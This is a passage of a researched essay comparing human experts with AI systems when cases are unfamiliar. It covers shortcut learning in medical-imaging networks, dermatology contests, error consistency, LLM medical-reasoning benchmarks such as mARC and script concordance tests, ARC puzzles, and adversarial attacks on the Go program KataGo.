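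Reasoning from how something works, such as inferring that a broken leg will keep a professor at home, is harder to measure. The Grandmasters in the third chess experiment did something similar. Recordings of them thinking aloud show that the best players were dissatisfied with their other plans, returned to the one they had set aside, and worked out how the changes on the board affected it. The other players had rejected the same plan because of a single feature that had ruled it out before.

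Finally, an expert can consult someone else. Kahneman and Klein write that weather forecasters and engineers tend to know where their competence ends and who would know better, but they give no numbers for this either. A study that Hults and colleagues cite offers indirect evidence that a second person can help. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients who were known to have them. Two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. A colleague may therefore help most when asked to look for something specific, but the first doctor has to suspect it before asking.

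## Do image-reading systems fail where specialists do not?

Image-reading programs often lose accuracy at a new hospital, and the best-documented reason is that they rely on shortcuts, cues that a radiologist would mostly ignore. Specialists might therefore keep their accuracy where programs lose theirs. The few studies that test both on the same changed images give this some support, but in some of them the change was new to the program and familiar to the doctors.

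### Shortcuts in X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They then tested them on new images from those two sources and from a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH and Indiana images. The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

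| Training images | Tested on both hospitals together | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined images, but much of that came from telling the two hospitals apart. It scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when the team tested it on one hospital at a time, so its fall to 0.815 in Indiana overstates how much accuracy it lost there. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia images, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scored 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from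 each.

The network was therefore probably no worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana than it had been before, but its first score had overstated its ability. To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues selected patients so that only the pneumonia rate could differ between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two hospitals. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored higher on images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

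The networks trained on images from a single hospital did worse on images from the other hospital, but not measurably worse on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop in performance there would have been hard to detect.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for shortcuts using only data from the original hospital. Their network detected hip fractures with an area under the curve of 0.78. Similar networks identified the scanner model almost perfectly from the same images, and often detected whether the X-ray order had been marked "priority". Such facts, taken from hospital records without any image, predicted fractures better than the image network did (0.89).

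The team then chose test patients without fractures who resembled the patients with fractures. Matching on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls lowered the network's score to 0.67. Also matching on the scanner and other hospital details lowered it to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

Some networks pass this test. Badgeley and colleagues repeated it on another team's hip-fracture network, which scored 0.99 both with and without matching. They had fewer facts to match on, so the test was less strict, but that network probably recognised the fractures themselves.

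The most extreme case comes from the first year of the pandemic, when many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so any feature that distinguished the sources also distinguished the two groups of patients. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks this way, using 408 images of infected patients from scientific articles and websites and over 112,000 images of other patients from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

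One cue was the small letter that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the left or right side, because its style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on one infected and one uninfected patient's X-rays. The swap multiplied the odds the network gave that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 by about a million. The networks also used the position of the patient's shoulders, which were higher in the images of infected patients.

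The articles might have shown more obvious cases than the Spanish hospitals saw. To test this, the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease in it, and the drop remained. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, even though all the Spanish images came from one region.

Some shortcuts can still work on images from a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could determine a patient's sex from the images in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a cue and keep part of its score without recognising the disease. So although a drop in score on outside images is good evidence of a problem, a steady score does not prove that the network uses medically relevant cues.

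Later researchers have found ways to detect or reduce some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect one type of shortcut at a time. Tests with these networks showed that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated, though those three could still contain other shortcuts. According to *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), networks rely less on shortcuts if people mark where the disease is on each training image, and the benefit is largest on images from elsewhere. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports better results at outside hospitals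 after training a network to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

Programs that read skin images can rely on shortcuts too. Finlayson and colleagues cite a test of a commercial melanoma program on the same moles before and after someone drew on the skin with a surgical marker. The program's specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether the skin was marked. This is unusually clear evidence because the moles themselves had not changed.

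### Doctors and programs on the same changed images

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is harder to interpret. Finlayson and colleagues also describe a program for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial at several Chinese hospitals. The patients in the trial may have been harder for eye doctors to diagnose too.

In 2018, Philipp Tschandl of the Medical University of Vienna and colleagues compared doctors around the world with 139 algorithms from an international contest, using 1,511 magnified photographs of skin lesions. Twenty-seven experts with more than ten years of experience correctly diagnosed an average of 18.8 out of every 30 images, while the three best algorithms averaged 25.4.

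The experts trailed the algorithms by 11.4% on images from clinics that had supplied training images, and still trailed by 3.6% on images from other clinics. The gap could have narrowed because the algorithms did worse or because the experts did better. LISAvienna, a Viennese life-sciences organisation, reports in its account of the study that the algorithms were significantly less accurate on images from the other clinics.

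The next year's contest included conditions that the algorithms had never been trained to recognise. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, report that 64 teams received 25,331 images from Vienna and Barcelona, showing eight skin conditions. Some test images showed other conditions, which the algorithms were supposed to place in a ninth category meaning "none of these". These images made up 2,047 of the 8,238 in the test set, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

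On most of the eight conditions they were trained on, the algorithms did better than a group of 18 dermatologists. On untrained conditions, the dermatologists were right 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%. Guessing at random among the nine answers would have been right 11% of the time. The 25 best entries classified 47.1% of the images of untrained conditions as malignant, which in a clinic would lead to many needless biopsies.

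An average score can hide this weakness. If the algorithms were 10 points ahead on the trained conditions and 20 points behind on untrained ones, they would still have the higher average as long as untrained conditions made up less than a third of the cases.

The dermatologists also got about three-quarters of these images wrong, even though the conditions were mostly familiar to them. Dermatologists see far more than eight skin conditions during their training, while the conditions in these images were new to the algorithms. The result shows that the doctors had broader knowledge, but not that they would cope better with a disease neither side had seen. The reason for the difference may not matter much, though, to a clinic choosing between the two.

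In the same contest, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across conditions, all weighted equally) was 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which the organisers had chosen to resemble everyday practice. The algorithms had trained on images from both cities, so the Barcelona images were probably harder rather than unfamiliar, and dermatologists may have found them harder too.

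Poor photographs provide a better test because they cause trouble for both doctors and programs. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* compares an algorithm with six general physicians on photographs of skin disorders. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 39.2% for the algorithm's first diagnosis and 36.8% for the physicians'. The algorithm was right for 43.2% of the adequate photographs and 32.9% of the inadequate ones, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. The algorithm was therefore probably about six percentage points ahead on the good photographs and four behind on the bad ones.

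This is close to the two-cue example, in which a change affected only one side. However, the physicians were not skin specialists, and specialists' performance can drop. The dermatologists in Groh's study scored four points lower on dark skin.

The same paper compares the algorithm with dermatologists on two other collections. The algorithm did about as well as two dermatologists on one (54.5% against 54.2%) and much worse than a different group on the other (46.5% against 60.1%). Because the dermatologists were different people, we can't tell how much of that gap came from the images.

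Doctors can also outperform an algorithm that had matched them when they get more information. In *Assessment of deep neural networks*, an algorithm distinguished malignant from benign skin growths about as well as 44 dermatologists who saw only photographs. But when the task was to name the exact disease in more than 10,000 past hospital cases, the algorithm was right 42.6% of the time, while the doctors who had looked after those patients had been right 65.4% of the time. Those doctors could feel the growth and ask how long it had been there. Naming the exact disease is also harder than judging whether a growth is malignant, so the two comparisons are not quite alike.

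Some image-reading systems have still matched specialists when tested in clinics. McKnight's Senior Living reports a study by Scott Menzies and colleagues in which a mobile phone algorithm came within 1.2 percentage points of specialists' accuracy on 172 suspicious lesions. With so few lesions, the true difference could be several points in either direction.

### Measuring whether two predictors make the same errors

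Most of these studies compare only average scores. In 2020, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a way to compare the errors themselves. Error consistency is how far two predictors err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is what this share would be if their errors were independent. For two predictors with accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is

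p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

In the two-cue example, the expert and the machine were each 80% accurate at the original hospital and disagreed on 32% of patients, so the observed agreement was 0.68. The expected agreement is also 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the error consistency is zero.

An image-reading system and a specialist can each be right about 80% of patients and still differ in how many errors they share. If both are wrong about the same 12% of patients and both right about 72%, their observed agreement is 0.84 and their error consistency is 0.5. If they make all their errors on the same patients, their error consistency is 1. It is negative if they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

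Error consistency is not very informative when both predictors are nearly always right, because there are few errors to compare. Researchers therefore make the task harder, but they then need a way to decide whether two different changes, such as blurring a picture and adding speckle to it, increase the difficulty equally.

### People and models on distorted pictures

Pictures of everyday objects are convenient for this because almost anyone can name a bear or a bicycle, and experimenters can distort the pictures by exact amounts. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a collection that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021. It contains people's answers to pictures from 16 categories, distorted for example by blurring them, lowering the contrast or keeping only the fine detail. Four people viewed the pictures at each level of each distortion.

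The team measured each distortion by how much it reduced people's accuracy. They first converted each accuracy a into its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. They then calculated

OOD score = (average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

OOD stands for "out of distribution", a machine learning term for data unlike a model's training data. Here the score measures how hard the pictures are for people, regardless of what the models trained on. The average logit on undistorted pictures was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If a distortion cut people's accuracy to 50%, where the logit is zero, its score would be −2.14 / 0.28, or about −7.6.

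A statistical clustering procedure sorted the scores into four levels. Xu and colleagues then compared people's errors with those of 31 models from three families. Convolutional neural networks, the type in the X-ray studies by Zech and DeGrave, analyze a picture by building up from small patches. Vision transformers can relate distant parts of a picture from the start. Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text.

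| Level | People's accuracy | Families whose errors were most like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to normal | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately reduced | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
| Far | Much lower | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
| Extreme | No better than chance | Excluded |

The rankings combine error consistency with misclassification agreement, which is how often two predictors choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The team divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another on the same distortion. They left out the extreme level because people guess at that level and share no pattern of errors for a model to match.

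Convolutional networks changed most between the two levels. Their errors were fairly similar to people's at the near level, but at the far level their error consistency with people fell almost to zero on blurred and speckled pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Earlier work found that these networks rely heavily on texture, which usually matches shape in ordinary pictures. A network that uses the fur and a person who uses the outline will both label a picture "bear", and may both make errors on the same slightly degraded pictures. Once a strong distortion removes the texture, they no longer agree. This is like the two formulas that gave nearly identical answers while X and Y were correlated.

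Vision transformers had the opposite pattern. On mildly changed pictures (the near level), their errors were the least like people's, even though they were often at least as accurate as the other models. On badly degraded pictures (the far level), their errors were about as similar to people's as those of the vision-language models. So neither high accuracy nor human-like errors on mildly changed pictures reliably predicts how a model will behave on badly degraded ones.

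The models were usually more accurate than people on undistorted pictures, but people often did better on badly blurred ones. People's accuracy also varied less across types of distortion, whereas a model might do well on one type and fail on another.

Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another. One person's mistake on a distorted picture was a better clue to how another person would respond than to how any model would. At the near level, several models chose the same wrong answer as a person almost as often as other people did, so some pictures mislead both people and models. But the models differed more from people in which pictures they got wrong.

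We can't tell from the study whether these differences come from the models' design or their training. Vision-language models, for example, learn from captions as well as pictures, so their more human-like errors may come from the captions. Most of the models are also several years old.

The scale also has a less obvious limitation in medicine, because it counts a change as large only if people find it difficult. The software upgrade that quadrupled one mammography program's recalls was almost invisible to people, so this scale would have put it at the reference level. The scale is useful for testing whether models do poorly on what people find hard, but it will miss changes that affect only the machine.

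### Do the gaps persist in current models?

Recent studies often test current models on old kinds of cases. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) describes a large general model for skin images and a test with human readers that used the same 1,511 images Tschandl had used seven years earlier. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) reports results on images from the contest that Combalia and colleagues analysed, but leaves out all 2,047 images of conditions absent from the training data because the model has no category for them. Neither study can show whether the 20-point gap between dermatologists and algorithms on those conditions has closed.

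Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compared radiologists with general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. The study shows another way a tie between AI and experts can mislead, although the images were not of a new kind. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray, and their majority view counted as correct. The team scored the models and three other radiologists against it.

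When only three of the five radiologists agree on a finding, the "correct" answer is in doubt. Another radiologist will match it about 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. If a test has many such cases, good and bad readers will get more similar scores. Elangovan and colleagues therefore separated the cases by how many of the five agreed. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of findings that a reader catches with the share of the reader's positive calls that are correct.

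For tubes and other support devices, the radiologists scored 0.98 where the five agreed, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 22 points lower. Where the five split three to two, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of about 0.76. The models did much better at detecting cloudy areas in the lung, scoring about 0.9 where the five agreed. Earlier studies had reported that programs matched radiologists on this collection, with F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.62 across five conditions. If uncertain cases partly explain that tie, radiologists could outperform the programs at a hospital with more clear-cut cases, even if neither group's skill had changed.

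The most relevant recent evidence on a real shift is still the Google breast-screening trial. The program's main problem was an outdated recall threshold, which is easier to correct than a reliance on the wrong cue. But the trial covered only one program and one disease, and we can't infer from it how current models would handle a condition missing from their training.

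## Do language models that match experts go wrong on unusual problems?

Large language models learn to predict the next word by training on huge amounts of text, and they can answer questions on almost any subject. By 2024 the best models scored as well as doctors on medical licensing questions. Several teams then wrote more unusual questions, on which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer, to test whether the models would still match doctors. One of these tests, called mARC, is especially useful because researchers gave it to two generations of models about a year apart.

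### A familiar cue and a fact that overrides it

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces the medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (mARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In each question, a familiar cue suggests a habitual response, but another fact makes that response wrong. The idea comes from research on fixation in human experts, such as the chess masters who saw the smothered mate and missed a shorter win.

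One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old who takes warfarin and aspirin, both of which make bleeding more likely. He has an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome", and has no brain, so he cannot have the brain bleed that would be the danger in an ordinary exam question. The right answer is to ask for more of his history, but OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to reverse the warfarin's effect because of a possible bleed inside the skull.

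Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, set out the logic as two rules:

- Blood thinners ⇒ probably a brain bleed (true by default)
- No brain → no brain bleed (always true)

The missing brain overrides the usual prediction, like Meehl's broken leg.

The questions needed only basic medical knowledge. Kim's team kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five physicians took the test and averaged 66%. The best models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored 50% and 48%. Several other models did no better than guessing, which would score about 20%.

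The models, even the best ones, were also more confident than their accuracy justified. The team asked each model every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and treated the consistency of its answers as a measure of its confidence.

### The same test a year later

In January 2026, Shidara and colleagues reported results for newer reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 75%. Three others (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast) did not differ significantly from the physicians. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (2026), Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau gave the same questions to 77 models, some of which appear below.

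| Test-taker | Score on mARC | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | Merenda and colleagues |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 75% | Shidara and colleagues |
| o3 | 68% | Merenda and colleagues |
| Five physicians | 66% | Kim and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56% | Merenda and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | Merenda and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | Kim and colleagues |
| o1 | 48% | Kim and colleagues |
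| GPT-4o | 34% | Merenda and colleagues |

The models' scores have improved a great deal, but the comparison with doctors is rough. Only five physicians took the test, so the true average for similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%. The physicians also had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds per question, while Shidara's team ran every reasoning model at its highest effort setting.

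Shidara and colleagues looked separately at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 11 of them, meaning that it chose the correct answer in at least 11 of 15 runs. It was reliably wrong on five and inconsistent on four. The physicians averaged 36% on these questions, but selecting the questions this way meant they could not average more than 40%.

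The figures are more useful for seeing whether Claude and the physicians made the same errors. If Claude got half of the four inconsistent questions right, it scored about 65% on the 20 questions that the physicians found hardest and about 78% on the other 80. Those 20 were therefore somewhat harder for Claude too, but around 18 of its 25 errors came on questions that most physicians answered correctly. So Claude made many errors that a typical physician would not have made, even though its average was equal or better.

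The test has other limits. Kim and colleagues wrote all the questions, and some of the answers are debatable. In one question, a boy has no left arm, has recently lost part of his right arm below the elbow, and has dangerously low blood pressure. The model o1 chose to measure his blood pressure again on his forehead, which is impossible. The official answer is to start "maintenance" fluids, although doctors would normally give a child in that state fluids much faster. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody is likely to meet such patients. They wanted to expose weaknesses in the models, and a high score on mARC is weak evidence of how a model would handle the rare cases that do turn up in hospitals.

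### Removing the expected answer

A simpler way to make a question unfamiliar is to remove the usual answer from its options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those.

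| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The change should hardly matter to a model that works out the diagnosis or treatment before comparing the options. A model that picks the option that best fits the description will often choose a wrong one when the right one is missing. The drops suggest that all six models relied on this second method to some extent, and that the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, relied on it less.

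However, no doctors took the altered test. People probably find it harder too, because they have to reject every other option instead of recognising one good answer. Exam questions often ask for the best available treatment, and a second-best treatment can look acceptable once the best is gone. The study is good evidence that models use the options as clues, but it can't show that they do this more than doctors do.

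Somewhat newer models still lose accuracy on similar questions. Merenda and colleagues tested models on 100 of the hardest MedQA questions and on a modified version of the same set. Some of the modified questions lack essential information, some concern invented subjects, and some include "none of the above" or "I don't know" as options. On the modified set, accuracy fell from 78% to 64% for OpenAI's o3, from 59% to 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 45% to 32% for GPT-4o. Part of the drop may be due to the larger number of answer options in the modified set.

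### Judging what a new fact changes

Questions on medical licensing exams usually supply all the necessary facts at once. Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, instead measure how a new fact changes the test-taker's judgment. The test-taker reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, learns something new, and rates how this changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (unchanged) to +2 (much more likely).

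Experts often disagree about such questions, so the usual scoring gives partial credit. If six out of ten experts answer +1, three answer 0 and one answers +2, a test-taker gets a full point for +1, half a point for 0 and a sixth of a point for +2. The score measures how closely a test-taker's judgments resemble those of experts, so it comes closer than most exams to testing process. But a model would lose points even when it was right and the experts were wrong.

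The neurology resident Liam McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten collections around the world. According to the abstract of an early version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, they compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). The published version covers ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. The models did as well as students on several collections, but not as well as senior residents or attending physicians.

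The ranking of the models is surprising when set beside their results on mARC.

| Model | mARC | Script concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 52% |
| o3 | 68% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 64% |

Leaving o3 aside, the models rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The model versions may differ slightly between the studies, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A better explanation is that the tests reward different habits. On mARC, one fact determines the answer, and a model does well if it draws the strict conclusion. In script concordance questions, a new fact often changes little or nothing, and PcMED Project reports that the reasoning models gave strong, definite answers too often. Knowing only that a model was "flexible" on one test is therefore not enough to predict how it would do on the other.

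Irrelevant facts caused the models the most trouble. McCoy told the student newspaper The Gateway, in *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, that about 30% of the questions contained information that should not have changed the diagnosis. The models treated this information as significant about 90% of the time, while clinicians recognised and ignored it.

A model can misjudge an irrelevant fact and still reach the right diagnosis when the diagnosis depends on many facts, as it did in the 512 exam cases that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*. They scattered ten irrelevant sentences through each case and asked nine freely downloadable models for a diagnosis. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. Blank space of the same length did no harm, so the meaning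 of the sentences probably caused the drop. Large models such as DeepSeek-R1 lost much less accuracy.

I have found no script concordance results for the latest models.

*ER-Reason* (2025) and similar projects may supply them. *ER-Reason* builds questions of this type from real emergency-department notes. Two attending physicians rate each new piece of evidence, and a third settles their disagreements.

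### Diagnosis with little information

Another way to depart from the exam format is to reveal a case in stages. Rao, Esmail and colleagues did this in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), testing 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published cases. At the start of each case, the models gave a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Later they chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned treatment.

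All of the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham. But they often failed more than 80% of the time at differential diagnosis, the earlier step of listing the conditions a patient might have.

That failure rate sounds worse than it is, because an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct condition and no incorrect one. If a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time. The team also left optional reasoning settings switched off, which probably held back some of the newest models. No doctors answered the questions, so the study can't show that models that otherwise match doctors fall behind them early in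 a case.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024 preprint; later version in *Science*, April 2026) did include doctors and found the opposite. Part of the study used 76 real emergency cases at three stages of care. The medical reference service epocrates reports that OpenAI's model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%. The model's lead was largest when the least information was available.

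The two studies can both be right, because one required a complete and exact list of conditions while the other looked for the correct diagnosis. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (allenlimd) criticises the scoring in a different part of the *Science* study, where the model scored 89% on planning care and doctors scored 34%. The scoring awarded points for 22 items and took none away for unnecessary tests, so a long list would beat a short, well-chosen one.

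The emergency cases involved ordinary patients, so they test how models handle missing information more than how they handle novelty. Results also vary by specialty. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly on a prenatal diagnosis exam. On questions about individual patients, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician, though this compares it with only one person.

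### Puzzles outside medicine

Medical questions test both reasoning and knowledge, so it is hard to tell why a model failed. With puzzles, researchers can change how familiar a problem is and keep everything else the same. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early language model, did at least as well as college students on problems like this.

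In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and three GPT models the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet printed above each question. If the new alphabet puts m after k, the answer to the example becomes ijm. People remained accurate, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. The models could usually say which letter came next in the new alphabet, so misreading it does not fully explain the drop.

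Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also require careful counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run computer code, it solved the problems about as well as people. This is good evidence against the claim that the model could not recognize the analogy. It also confirms that the model and the students had reached similar scores in different ways, since the students didn't need to run code when the alphabet changed.

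Another family of puzzles began with François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) of 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a transformation, and the test-taker applies it to a new grid. An easier version, ConceptARC, has 480 tasks based on simple ideas such as "inside" and "same". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that in ConceptARC's first trial, people scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 25%.

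Two years later, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Claas Beger and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC. They asked each model for a finished grid and for the rule behind it in words. They then judged by hand whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. People had also given their rules.

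In an invented puzzle, the largest shape disappears in every example and is always red. "Remove the largest shape" and "remove the red shape" both produce the right grids, and they give different answers only when the largest shape is another colour. When the models received the grids as numbers standing for colours, some of them matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features such as colour more often than people's did. When the models received pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of their rules were still the intended ones. Scoring only the finished grids could therefore overstate or understate a model's ability at abstraction.

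The rule a model states is only indirect evidence of how it reached its answer, because a model, like a person, may write down a rule it didn't use. But if the rule is wrong or superficial, researchers can use it to predict which new grids the model will get wrong, and then test that prediction.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so it partly reflects how the player reached the solution, as well as whether it did. A program that finds the solution only after thousands of random moves scores very little.

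At the launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two articles by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra reached 100% in a run verified by ARC Prize, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A weakness that looked fundamental in the spring had largely disappeared by the end of the year. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows how much scores depend on the software around a model, such as how it presents the game and stores earlier moves.

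### Superhuman Go programs that lost to a strange plan

The clearest case of a strong system failing on unusual problems comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to escape. Such positions rarely arise in normal play, so KataGo's training had included few of them. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

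In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, running repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attacker, but none stopped newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the same ring.

A person who understands why the ring is in danger should recognise that danger in a new form. The defended programs seem to have learned only particular versions of the threat. But these failures took a determined search to find, and KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally. A system with an outstanding record can therefore have serious gaps, but the results don't show how often anyone would run into them by accident.

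### More flexible, or better prepared?

The improvement on mARC and ARC-AGI-3 has two plausible explanations. The newer models may work through unfamiliar problems more flexibly, or their training may now include more kinds of problem, so fewer are unfamiliar. Both may be true, and practice on varied problems may make a model flexible. The difference matters for cases no one thought to include in training.

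Some evidence suggests that reasoning models and newer models are more flexible. In Bedi's test, the two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 percentage points when the expected answer was removed, while the other models lost 26 to 38. The newer models' answers to mARC also use the decisive fact. GPT-5.1, for example, rejected the idea of measuring blood pressure on the boy's forehead. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no instructions to memorise, so a model must find out how each one works as it plays.

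Other evidence favours better preparation as the explanation. Kim and colleagues posted the mARC questions online in February 2025, months before Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5.1 came out, so the questions could have been in the models' training data. Merenda and colleagues checked for memorised questions, but their method can miss them. Developers can also train models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 without seeing the games used for scoring. Writing out more steps does not by itself make a model flexible. Qwen3-32B scored 53% on mARC when it answered without writing out steps and 45% when it wrote them out.

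Testing models on new questions would help to separate the explanations. If a model does much worse on mARC-style questions written after its training ended, its original score probably came partly from training on the published ones. A model that does equally well might still have trained on traps of the same type, so a more demanding test would use a type of trap that nobody has published.

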